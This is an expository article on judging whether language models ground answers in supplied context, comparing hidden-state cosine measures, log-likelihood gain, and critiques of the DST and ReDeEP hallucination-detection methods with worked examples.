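# Hidden-state similarity to context as a measure of grounding in language models

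## Hidden states, cosine similarity and what it means to use a context

Hidden-state similarity measures are used to judge whether a language model has used a text supplied with a question. They compare the model's internal vectors, as it writes its answer, with vectors that represent the text, and treat a small angle between the two as a sign that the text influenced the answer. They are mainly of practical interest for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them, often with citations. Readers want to know whether the model relied on those passages, but the wording of the answer seldom shows this, because the model can also draw on parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights (the numbers set during training) and needs no passage.

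Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that contains this fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then cited the document because the word appears there. The output is the same in both cases, which is why examining the model's hidden states is appealing.

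### What there is to compare

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. The hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token position after one layer. Many papers call it the residual-stream state, because each layer adds its result to a running total. Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add to this total. Attention heads bring information to a position from earlier positions, with weights that set how much each earlier token contributes. Only they can carry information from a passage to the positions where the answer forms. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a study of hallucination in RAG, follows earlier work in treating the feed-forward layers as the main store of parametric knowledge.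 After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final hidden state into one score (a logit) per vocabulary item. A further step converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A researcher can also apply the unembedding to the hidden state of a middle layer and read off the highest-scoring words. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in 2020. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction on the assumption that later layers add nothing. How well the method works depends on the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the readings in GPT-2 move fairly steadily towards the final answer, but that in BLOOM and OPT 125M the top word in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. Any similarity measure that uses the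 logit lens to pick its comparison words has the same problem.

The comparison itself is old and simple. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2) have a dot product of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and each has length 3, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Replacing b with c = (2, −2, 1) gives a dot product of 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Doubling every number in a changes neither cosine, because cosine depends only on direction. Cosine ranges from −1 to 1. Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

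The cosine formula does not specify which two vectors to compare, so every measure needs a layer, a token position, a set of context items (context tokens, whole passages, image patches, or vocabulary words that fit the context) and a way of pooling many items into one vector or many cosines into one score. Sun and colleagues use last-layer states. For each attention head, they select the 10% of context tokens that the head weights most, average their states, and take the cosine between this average and the state of the token the model has just produced. They then average the cosines over all tokens of the answer. They have reasons for each step, but call their scores "intuitive proxies" that may not be exact.

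These choices can reverse a trend. *Putting words in context* (Aina, Gulordava and Boleda, 2019) tested how well the hidden states of an LSTM, an older recurrent model, captured what an ambiguous word meant in its sentence. Human annotators had supplied substitutes that fitted the sentence, such as "exhibition" for one use of "show". The researchers averaged the substitutes' vectors and trained a small network to predict that average from a hidden state. For states that had received the word as input, the mean cosine between prediction and target fell from 0.61 in the first layer to 0.58 in the third. For states that the model used to predict the word without seeing it, the cosine rose with depth, from 0.36 to 0.41. The differences between layers are small compared with the spread across examples (about 0.15), but the gap between the two kinds of state is larger than that spread. The word's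 ordinary vector, which is identical in every sentence, already had a cosine of 0.45 with the target, so a good part of the similarity was present without any context.

### Topic, support, encoding and use

People may conclude from a high cosine similarity that the model "used the context", a phrase that covers four different relations between a context and an answer. Any of these relations can hold while another fails.

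A context can be on the same topic as the answer without supporting it. Wallat and colleagues pair their first Berlin document with another that reports that Berlin has the best night-life. The second document shares the key word with the answer but gives no reason to believe the answer is correct.

Support is a stronger relation, in which the context states or entails what the answer says, whether or not the model relied on it. Some researchers require only support. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), for example, counts anything the input context entails as contextual knowledge, even if the model could have given the same answer without it. The same paper separates support from truth, since a model can faithfully follow an inaccurate context. Grounding in the strict sense requires both that the context supports the answer and that the model used it. This is close to what Wallat and colleagues require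 of a faithful citation, which is that the document supports the statement and has a causal effect on it.

They also tested how often citations fail the causal part. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, answer questions with citations, copied a few words of each answer into a document that did not support it, and ran the model again. When the altered document was one the model had judged relevant but never cited, the model now cited it in 57% of the re-runs in which the original statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, dropped this filter and added a control without planted words. In one of their cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,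 a much smaller model, the citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These lower figures are better measured, but they come from a different model. Both experiments show that a citation is weak evidence that the model used the cited document, but they do not show where the answer itself came from.

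A hidden state encodes information from the context if some procedure can recover that information from the vector. Cosine similarity is about the simplest such procedure, but researchers more often train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) reports that information can be encoded in hidden states without reaching the output. The models had to find one item in a long prompt, and in at least one layer a probe could locate the item almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong answer or denied that the item was there.

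The mismatch also runs the other way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Probes easily decoded the count from some final-layer states, but replacing those states no longer affected the prediction. Replacing middle-layer states flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little from them. For language models, the standard reference is a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property from the representation and observed how the model's behavior changed. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the task. There is no obvious reason why this result should not also apply to cosine similarity, which is a cruder readout than a trained probe.

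### Use as a change in the output

Use is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A model used a context item if its output changes when someone removes or alters the item and holds everything else fixed. The simplest way to put a number on this is to compare how probable an answer is with the context and without it. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, call the difference the contextual log-likelihood gain:

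gain = log p(answer | question, context) − log p(answer | question)

If the passage raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4, or about 1.39. For an answer of several tokens, the formula sums the differences over the tokens, so long answers can accumulate large gains. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) therefore averages the differences over the tokens instead.

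The idea comes from machine translation. In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021), Fernandes, Yin and colleagues observed that a model that can use earlier sentences may not do so, and they defined context usage as the information gained from adding the context. They required the same model to be used with and without the context, because otherwise the difference could come from training or architecture. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extended the measure from whole corpora to single sentences and words, where it equals the difference above.

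Fernandes and colleagues also checked the gain against cases where the model plainly uses the context, picking the right translation with it and the wrong one without it. The correlation was modest, between 0.21 and 0.37. The statistic is a form of the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. It equals the cosine similarity of the two lists after each list's mean is subtracted from it. A correlation below 1 is partly to be expected, because the gain also includes shifts in probability too small to change which translation the model picks.

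That sensitivity is the main reason to prefer probabilities to a count of changed answers. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a context that lowers the probability of an answer from 95% to 51%. The top answer stays the same, so the count does not change, but the gain is −0.62. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) scores how far a context shifts the whole distribution over answers. *SCORE* (2026) measures the effect of individual claims by removing them from the context one at a time and recording the drop in the model's confidence.

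Liu and colleagues compute the gain for the correct answer, so it is negative when the model follows a misleading passage, even though the model has used the context. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, their six open-weight models answered 44% to 75% correctly with no context, 82% to 91% with a correct passage, and 30% to 41% when the passage contained a false answer.

A gain near zero is harder to interpret. If the model has the answer in its weights and also reads it in the passage, either source is enough to produce the answer, so removing the passage changes nothing even if the model used it. Altering the passage is the better test here. One of the conditions Wallat and colleagues list is that if the relevant information in the document changes, the statement or the process behind it should change as well.

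An output can also change for reasons that have little to do with what a passage contains. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from the context. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages, and necessarily a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. The passages had a large effect even though none of their content went into an answer.

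### One question, four cases

An invented question shows how similarity and use can combine: "The Harwick ferry stops at nine on weekdays. When does the last one leave on Sunday?" The right answer is six. The probabilities below are made up, and a passage is "similar" if it shares subject and vocabulary with the answer.

| Passage | Timetable in training data? | p("six") without and with passage | Gain | Similar | Used |
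|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The last Sunday ferry from Harwick leaves at six." | no | 0.20, 0.80 | 1.39 | yes | yes |
| The same sentence | yes | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.01 | yes | hardly |
| "On the day of rest, licensed operators cease work three hours before their usual time." | no | 0.20, 0.60 | 1.10 | no | yes |
| "Prune apple trees in late winter." | no | 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | no | no |

We also assume that the model that saw the timetable in training still answers six when "six" is changed to "seven" in the passage. If its answer changed, the passage would count as used. The by-law about the day of rest mentions neither the ferry nor the number six, and the model has to infer the answer from it.

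A cosine measure is useful to the extent that it distinguishes answers that used the passage from answers that did not. The usual metric is the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. If three answers that used the passage score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two that did not score 0.5 and 0.3, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83.

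The pair of cases with the identical ferry sentence looks like the hardest to separate, and some evidence supports this. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tried to distinguish claims a model had memorised from those it took from the context. On five of six models, the two signals measured with the passage in the prompt were indistinguishable from chance. The paper's explanation is that a passage adds little to a claim the model is already confident about, and that both kinds of claim look alike once the passage is present. The useful signals were the model's behaviour before it saw the passage and how much the passage changed that behaviour. A cosine measured only while the model is answering cannot capture this change.

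Researchers who favour similarity measures hold that cosine similarity tracks how a model integrates a context. In their view, the model's hidden states move towards what the context is about as the model takes it in, and drift away when the model hallucinates. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues argue this in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) for concepts that they decode at the answer position, and Sun and colleagues argue it for the passages to which attention heads give most weight. Sceptics reply that cosine similarity mostly reflects topic or the geometry of the vectors, in particular anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to share a common direction whatever they encode. Another objection is that only interventions, which are deliberate changes to the input or to an internal vector, can show that a model uses a context. This objection would hold even if the geometry caused no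 problems. In line with it, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) asks researchers to link what they find in a representation to later states or to behaviour.

The by-law is a fair test between the first two views. If cosine tracks integration, the hidden state at "six" should be close to the by-law's hidden states, because attention has moved information about the rule to that position. If cosine tracks topic, the ferry sentence should score high for both models and the by-law should score low, regardless of how either model used them.

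## The case for alignment with context-consistent concepts

Researchers can compare a hidden state with words that fit the context, rather than with the context itself. Bhatia and colleagues do this in a method they call Distributional Semantics Tracing (DST), named after the idea in linguistics that words used in similar surroundings have similar meanings. Models learn such associations in training, and the group explains hallucination by proposing that these associations sometimes outweigh the prompt. In their account, the hidden state drifts through the layers towards concepts that fit each other well, because they often occurred together in the training text, but do not fit the prompt.

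One of the paper's examples is the word "bank" in a prompt about a river. "River" and "water" fit this context. "Money" and "finance" also belong together, but they fit the other meaning of "bank", and when a model gets the question wrong, its hidden state moves towards them. The other example is a prompt about Elon Ganor, which the model answers with the far more famous Elon Musk. The October 2025 version of the paper calls this a "reasoning shortcut hijack", in which the strong association between "Elon" and Musk leads the model to Musk before it has used the surname.

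Comparing the hidden state with words that fit the passage has an advantage over comparing it with the passage itself. In the ferry example, a person can work out that the by-law implies six and then measure how close the hidden state is to "six", even if the by-law's own words are far from it.

### How the score is computed

DST takes its measurements at the answer position, the token position from which the model predicts its answer. It scores the vocabulary there with the logit lens, keeps the K highest-scoring words as its concepts and splits them into a set F, which fits the context, and a set R, which fits a rival reading. For each concept c and each layer ℓ, it then takes the cosine between the hidden state h and the concept's unembedding vector u, which is the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to that word:

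s(ℓ, c) = (h_ℓ · u_c) / (‖h_ℓ‖ ‖u_c‖)

Dividing by the length of u_c prevents words with long vectors from scoring high on every prompt. The Contextual Alignment Score (CAS) is the share of the total absolute cosine that falls on the fitting words:

CAS(ℓ) = Σ_{c in F} |s(ℓ, c)| / Σ_{c in F or R} |s(ℓ, c)|

CAS ranges from 0, when all of the similarity is with competing words, to 1, when all of it is with fitting words. DST also runs small causal tests to estimate how strongly the concepts support one another, and maps the results for each layer, but CAS is calculated from the cosines alone.

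Bhatia and colleagues track CAS through the network and identify three layers: the onset layer, where the drift begins; the inversion layer, where CAS falls below 0.8; and the commitment layer, from which the prediction is effectively irreversible. "Inversion" is a strong word for a threshold of 0.8, because at that value the fitting words still have four times as much absolute cosine as the competing ones. The competing words have more only when CAS is below 0.5.

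The invented numbers below show how the score behaves.

| Case | Fitting words | Competing words | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | river 0.12, water 0.08 | money 0.03, finance 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 |
| Hidden state turns away from "finance" | river 0.12, water 0.08 | money 0.03, finance −0.12 | 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57 |
| More competing words | two words, each 0.10 | six words, each 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 |

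In the middle row, the hidden state now points away from "finance", which ought to count in favour of the river reading, but the absolute value turns −0.12 into 0.12 and CAS drops well below the inversion threshold. Negative cosines should be rare among words that score high at the layer where DST picks them, since high scores usually go with positive cosines. They are more likely if a researcher follows a fixed list of words back to earlier layers. Setting negative cosines to zero would solve the problem and give a CAS of 0.87 here.

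In the last row, the hidden state is equally close to all eight words, and CAS is 0.25 only because six of them are competitors. Comparing the average cosine of the two sets would give 0.5, which is the sensible score when neither reading is closer. More generally, when the cosines are about equal, CAS is close to the proportion of words that are in the context-consistent set. Anything that raises all the cosines together, such as a direction that all hidden states share, pushes the score towards that proportion. The number of words in each set therefore has to be similar across examples for their scores to be comparable.

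### The test on Racing Thoughts

The evidence for CAS comes from a dataset that Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) built for *Racing Thoughts* to study how models fail to use context when interpreting a word. Each item has a subject (such as "bank"), a cue that settles how to interpret it (such as a sentence about holding a fishing rod), and a yes/no question. One part covers 20 ambiguous words. A second covers countries whose capital, according to the prompt, has just been renamed, for example from Cairo to Beirut. The third covers 40 professions, with a cue that reveals whether the person is a man or a woman. The right answer is always the one the prompt supports, even when it is false in the real world, so an error is a contextual hallucination.

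The dataset is a good test of the drift account for two reasons. First, the competing reading is known in advance, which determines which concepts the hidden state should and should not approach. Second, small changes to an item reverse the right answer, such as changing a river cue to one about a deposit, or asking about a financial institution instead of a geographical feature. The prompts in each minimal pair have almost the same words and the same topic, so a measure that responds only to topic should not be able to distinguish them.

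Because some models tend to say "yes" regardless of the question, Lepori and colleagues pair each question whose answer is "yes" with one whose answer is "no", and count the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. Guessing gives 25% on this scoring. Their main model, Gemma-2-9B, was at ceiling when the prompt contained only the cue and the question, but did much worse when they inserted up to five unrelated sentences. They attribute the errors to the question tokens reading from an ambiguous word such as "bank" before the model has finished working out its meaning, and their causal experiments support this explanation.

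Bhatia and colleagues tested four much smaller models, SmolLM2-135M, Qwen3-0.6B, OLMo2-1B and Llama3.2-1B, on 750 examples each. The Pearson correlation between CAS at the final layer and error was −0.863, so answers were more often wrong when alignment was low. A linear relationship with CAS would account for about 74% of the variation in errors. The correlation is far stronger than the modest one that Fernandes and colleagues found between the gain from a context and clear cases of its use.

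The paper also reports that an LLM judge gave DST's explanations of why a model answered as it did an average faithfulness score of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for causal path tracing, the best single rival method, and 0.49 for reading off words with the logit lens. This score does not measure CAS. The judge receives the prompt, the output and the explanation, but not the hidden states, and its rating depends partly on whether the proposed mechanism is plausible. If a model took a trunk for a car part, the explanation that it ignored "forest" can therefore get a high rating whether or not that happened inside the model. The October 2025 version instead describes its faithfulness scores as the output of a composite formula, which the group then checked against five LLM judges.

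Evidence for the drift itself also comes from a model that describes images. *ROT* (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 items from CHAIR, a benchmark that checks descriptions for objects that are not in the picture, and computed the cosine between each token's hidden state and two vectors, one for the text so far and one for the image. The hidden states of hallucinated tokens were substantially further from both the text and the image than those of factual tokens. A common theory is that such errors occur because the model relies too much on the text and too little on the image, but in that case the hidden states of hallucinated tokens should have been unusually close to the text.

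This is useful support because the comparison vectors come from the context itself, so nobody has to sort words into right and wrong ones. But it supports only part of the account, since a hidden state that is far from the context need not be near a coherent set of rival concepts. The result is also a difference between averages, and hallucinated tokens may differ from factual ones in other ways that could affect the cosine, such as how common the words are or how late they come in the description.

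### Why final-layer CAS partly restates the output

The strength of the correlation has a less interesting explanation. At the final layer, the model computes its scores for the next word from the same vectors that CAS uses. The logit of a word c is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final hidden state:

z_c = h · u_c

The cosine is this number divided by two lengths, so s(c) = z_c / (‖h‖ ‖u_c‖). The length of h is the same for every word and cancels when CAS divides one sum by the other:

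CAS = Σ_{c in F} (|z_c| / ‖u_c‖) / Σ_{c in F or R} (|z_c| / ‖u_c‖)

This formula depends only on the logits and the fixed lengths of the unembedding vectors. Models normalise the hidden state before they apply the unembedding, a step that *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) writes out as part of the logit lens. The identity is exact if CAS uses the normalised state, but only approximate if it uses the state before normalisation, because the normalisation includes learned weights.

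Bhatia and colleagues also chose K so that the concepts would include both the right answer and the wrong answer. Suppose that these are the only two concepts, that their vectors have the same length and that both logits are positive. Then CAS is above 0.5 exactly when the right answer has the higher logit, and the model therefore gives it the higher probability. In this case CAS at the final layer does not predict the error, because both are determined by the same comparison of logits. With more concepts the match is looser, since the other words also contribute to the sums.

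In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show how closely output logits track a model's answers to yes/no questions. They asked models that take images as input 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture, and subtracted the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes" at the output layer. The sign of this difference matched the model's answer on all 9,000 questions in every run but one, where it matched on 8,998. This match is not evidence about how models perceive images. CAS combines the logits with a division into fitting and competing words, which encodes the right answer, so it will almost certainly predict whether the output is wrong.

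The problem is clearest in a hypothetical model that ignores the cue and gives "yes" a logit of 6 and "no" a logit of 4 on every question. If these two words are the concepts and their vectors are equally long, CAS is 0.6 whenever the right answer is "yes" and 0.4 whenever it is "no". The model always answers "yes", so it is wrong exactly when the right answer is "no". The correlation between CAS and error is therefore −1, although the hidden state neither responded to the context nor drifted. The real models are unlikely to be this crude, but small models with a bias towards "yes" would produce some of the same effect. Scoring by question pairs, as Lepori and colleagues do, removes this bias from the accuracy figures but not from a correlation over single examples.

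CAS differs somewhat from the model's output, but the differences are hard to interpret. A model's probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, whereas CAS depends on the size of the logits themselves. If the right answer has a logit of 2 and the wrong one a logit of 1, CAS is 0.67 (again with vectors of equal length). If the logits are 12 and 11, CAS is 0.52, although the right answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one in both cases. With logits of −1 and −3, the right answer is more than seven times as probable, but CAS is only 0.25 because it uses absolute values. There is no obvious reason to think these differences carry extra information about the context.

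### A correlation with a yes/no outcome

It is also unclear what the −0.863 was computed from. Each example is either right or wrong, which limits how strong a Pearson correlation over single examples can be. If CAS values are spread evenly over some range and half of the answers are wrong, a score that separates right from wrong answers perfectly has a correlation of −0.866. If the values follow a bell curve, perfect separation gives only about −0.80. A correlation of −0.863 over single examples would therefore mean either that CAS separated the answers almost perfectly or that its values clustered at the two ends of the range. Both are possible at the final layer, given how much of the output the score contains.

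Grouping the examples before computing the correlation is another possibility, and it can change the result a great deal. In an invented example, twelve answers fall into three groups of four. The answers have a CAS of 0.4 in the first group, 0.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third, and the groups contain three, two and one wrong answers respectively. The correlation between CAS and error is −0.41 over the twelve individual answers, but −1 over the three groups, whose error rates are 75%, 50% and 25%. Both figures are correct, but only the first describes how well CAS works on an individual answer.

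The October 2025 version is some evidence for this, but it isn't conclusive. It uses a different score, DSS, and discusses the relative strength of the links in its concept maps, whereas the later version uses cosines with vocabulary words. Its abstract gives the same value, −0.863, but as a correlation between the coherence of what it calls the contextual pathway and hallucination rates, which have to be computed over groups of examples. An AUROC over single examples, reported separately for each model, would be easier to interpret than either version of the correlation.

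### What earlier layers could add

CAS would be more interesting if it predicted errors from a layer where the output could still change. The dot product with an unembedding vector is not yet a logit there, and a falling score could be a warning. The number of layers where this is possible depends on when the model settles on an answer.

Lepori and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last prompt token in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong. The difference between the "yes" and "no" logits was the same for both groups until the middle of the network, and from around layer 20 it clearly indicated the eventual answer. Bendre and colleagues found something similar in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, where a wrong "yes" was decodable by layer 12. After such a point, CAS is probably an early reading of an answer that is already determined.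 A system could still use it to stop before writing the wrong word, but it would do little to explain the error, so the case for drift depends on the earlier layers.

The answer position may be the wrong place to measure at those layers. Lepori and colleagues also examined the hidden state of the ambiguous word. They copied it into a new prompt that asked the model to describe what the word referred to, and had another language model judge which sense the description matched. The right sense appeared at later layers when the original prompt contained unrelated sentences. It appeared less often at any layer on questions the model later got wrong. A CAS computed at "bank", with river and money words as concepts, could test which sense the hidden state represents without a generated description. It would also avoid most of the circularity, since the model does not produce its answer from that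 position.

Other measures show that the middle of the network holds information about errors that the output lacks. Yang and colleagues apply the logit lens at every layer and record only the entropy of the resulting word distribution, which is higher when the probability is spread over more words. They measure this separately for the hidden state and for what the attention heads and the feed-forward layer add to it, then train a small classifier on the results. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, the classifier had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer is under the model's output distribution, had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75.

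This is more encouraging for the general idea of following a hidden state through the layers than for a fixed marker such as 0.8. When Yang and colleagues used the entropy of the hidden state at a single layer, the most informative depth varied by model and dataset. It was in the early or middle layers on some questions with a supplied passage, but near the end on TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory. Their experiment also differs from ordinary use because, in the benchmark setting they describe, the text the model processes already contains the wrong answer. The entropy may therefore partly reflect a conflict between that answer and what the model would have written.

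Image models also encode information in their hidden states that does not reach the output. When LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes", rightly or wrongly, to a question about whether an object was in a picture, a probe trained by Bendre and colleagues could detect from layer 8 onwards whether the object was really there. CAS measures similarity only along the directions of K vocabulary words, so it would miss information stored in any other direction. A low score may mean that the context has been lost, or that it is still present in a form the chosen words do not capture.

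A good test of CAS would fix the layer and the threshold on one set of examples and measure the AUROC on another. It would also compare CAS with the plain difference between the two answers' logits at the same layer, which CAS needs to outperform to justify its extra steps. Bendre and colleagues tested whether a method for correcting hallucinations depended on the individual image by replacing its correction for each question with one constant for all 9,000 questions and comparing the accuracy. A similar control for CAS would compute the score from hidden states of the same prompts without the cue. If the score still predicted the errors, CAS would be measuring something other than the context.

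### Who decides which concepts fit

Even a CAS that passed this test would need someone to sort the concepts into context-consistent and competing sets. This is simple on Racing Thoughts, because the people who wrote the cue also specified the right reading. It is harder in other cases from the DST paper. One prompt asks for the missing word in an analogy: a spark is to a wildfire as a single vote is to an… The right answer is "election", but the model answers "democracy". Both words fit a sentence about voting, so whoever sorts the concepts has to solve the analogy to know that "democracy" belongs in the competing set.

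The difficulty is greater in retrieval-augmented generation, where a person or another model would have to read the retrieved passages and list the words that fit them before CAS can be computed. A person or model that can do this reliably can usually check the answer directly, so CAS suits research on known errors better than monitoring a system whose right answers are unknown.

The score also does not distinguish between an answer the model took from the passage and one it remembered. In the ferry example, "six" fits the passage and has a high logit whether or not the model already knew the timetable, so CAS at the answer position should be high in both cases. The score is closer to a measure of whether the passage supports the answer than of whether the model used the passage.

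In the limitations section of the October 2025 version, Bhatia and colleagues concede that DST depends on the quality of the model's representations. They describe its concept maps as approximations, because a single vector can mix several meanings. They expect models with poorer representations to hallucinate more and to give a weaker signal. The method requires a lot of computation, and each trace explains only one prompt, so general conclusions need many traces. They have not causally isolated the associative and contextual pathways across architectures and tasks, and they present the division as a hypothesis for others to test. This is a reasonable defence of DST as a way to generate explanations, but it does not resolve the problem with the correlation. Noisy representations and mixed meanings would make a real relationship look weaker, while the overlap between final-layer CAS and the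 logits makes it look stronger.

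## The case for similarity to the passages the model attends to

The External Context Score (ECS) compares an answer with the parts of the passage that the model attends to most, so nobody has to decide which words fit the context. Sun and colleagues introduced it in October 2024 as one half of ReDeEP, their method for detecting hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation. A system can compute ECS for any question without knowing the right answer, which makes it more practical than CAS for monitoring.

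Sun and colleagues study cases in which the retrieved text is accurate and relevant, but the answer contradicts it or adds something it does not support. In their account, copying heads fail to carry the necessary information forward from the passage, or the model loses it afterwards, while later feed-forward layers add too much parametric knowledge to the residual stream. They use ECS to measure how well the model uses the passage, and the Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) to measure what the feed-forward layers add.

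A copying head is an attention head that tends to make the words it attends to more likely in the output. Researchers can detect this tendency from the model's weights without running the model on any text. Multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's weight matrices and the unembedding matrix gives a large matrix that describes how attending to each vocabulary word changes every logit. If most of this matrix's eigenvalues are positive, the head usually copies. Finding the eigenvalues of such a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so Sun and colleagues estimate the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues from the matrix entries.

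### From attention weights to a hallucination score

For one head and one answer token, ECS is the cosine between the token's final-layer hidden state, x_n, and e, the average final-layer state of the 10% of context tokens that the head weights most:

e = (1/|I|) Σ_{j in I} x_j

ECS(ℓ, h, n) = (e · x_n) / (‖e‖ ‖x_n‖)

Here, I is the set of selected tokens and h is a head in layer ℓ. The ECS of a response is the average over its tokens. Llama2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each response has 1,024 scores.

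PKS compares the model's predictions just before and just after a feed-forward layer. The logit lens turns the two hidden states into word distributions P and Q, and PKS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

PKS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

PKS is 0 if the layer leaves the distribution unchanged. If a layer in the ferry example changes the probabilities of "six" and "nine" from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2, PKS is about 0.19. It is also 0.19 if the layer makes the opposite change, from the Sunday time to the weekday time. PKS therefore measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. Attributing that change to parametric knowledge is an assumption, because the layer may also be processing information that attention has just brought in from the passage.

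ReDeEP combines the two scores into one:

hallucination score = α Σ PKS − β Σ ECS

The sums cover only selected feed-forward layers and copying heads. Sun and colleagues call α and β regression coefficients, but they report α as 1 throughout and select the settings, including the number of heads and layers, on validation data. They used one head and ten feed-forward layers for Llama2-7B, and three heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers for Llama3-8B. Using nearly all the layers for Llama3-8B fits poorly with an explanation centred on the later ones.

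The method also has a faster version that works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the answer, it finds the context chunk that receives the highest average attention from the language model, then computes the cosine similarity between the two chunks' embeddings from BGE, a separate text-embedding model. This comparison doesn't use the language model's hidden states.

### Results on RAGTruth

Most of the evidence comes from RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. It covers question answering, news summaries and texts written from structured data. The hallucinations arose naturally, which makes RAGTruth a more serious test than datasets whose builders told a model to hallucinate. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) report that a fine-tuned classifier had an F1 score (a combination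 of precision and recall) of 99.6% on one dataset of prompted hallucinations, but only 66% to 69% on natural ones.

With Llama2-7B-chat, the average ECS was higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. The difference tended to be larger in heads with a higher copying score, although the correlation was only 0.41. PKS, by contrast, was higher for hallucinated responses in the later layers.

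For the same model, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.7325 in the token version and 0.7458 in the chunk version. The best competing method, RAGAS, reached 0.7290. RAGAS has GPT-4o-mini break the response into short claims and check each against the context. The token version's lead of 0.0035 is negligible, but ReDeEP doesn't need a second language model. With Llama3-8B, the token version had an AUROC of 0.7522, compared with 0.7092 for the best competitor, a classifier trained on hidden states.

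Sun and colleagues also tested each score without the other. These are the AUROC values on RAGTruth:

| Model | Version | ECS alone | PKS alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | token | 0.7234 | 0.6950 | 0.7325 |
| Llama2-7B | chunk | 0.7098 | 0.6180 | 0.7458 |
| Llama2-13B | token | 0.8040 | 0.7214 | 0.8181 |
| Llama2-13B | chunk | 0.7231 | 0.6614 | 0.8244 |
| Llama3-8B | token | 0.7336 | 0.6102 | 0.7522 |
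| Llama3-8B | chunk | 0.6923 | 0.6082 | 0.7285 |

Most of the token version's performance comes from ECS, since adding PKS raises the AUROC by less than 0.02. ECS alone does better with hidden states than with BGE embeddings for all three models. This is the best evidence in the paper that final-layer states contain something useful beyond the similarity of the two texts. But on the second dataset, Dolly (AC), ECS alone does better with BGE for all three models, though only slightly for Llama3-8B.

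A low ECS could mean that the heads attended to the wrong part of the passage, or that they attended to the right part and the model lost the information later. To find out which was more common, Sun and colleagues took hallucinated responses from Llama2-7B and located the part of the document that received the most attention during the hallucination. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this part contained the information that the response conflicted with. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually loses information after attending to it. If they are right, a detector based only on attention weights would miss most hallucinations, and comparing hidden states would be an improvement.

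The result agrees with the finding in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* that hidden states can encode the location of an item the model fails to report. But 77.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4o would have approved a randomly chosen part of the same document. High attention also does not show that a head passed on the relevant fact. Sun and colleagues disturbed heads and feed-forward layers in their experiments, which directly tests those components but not the cosine similarity.

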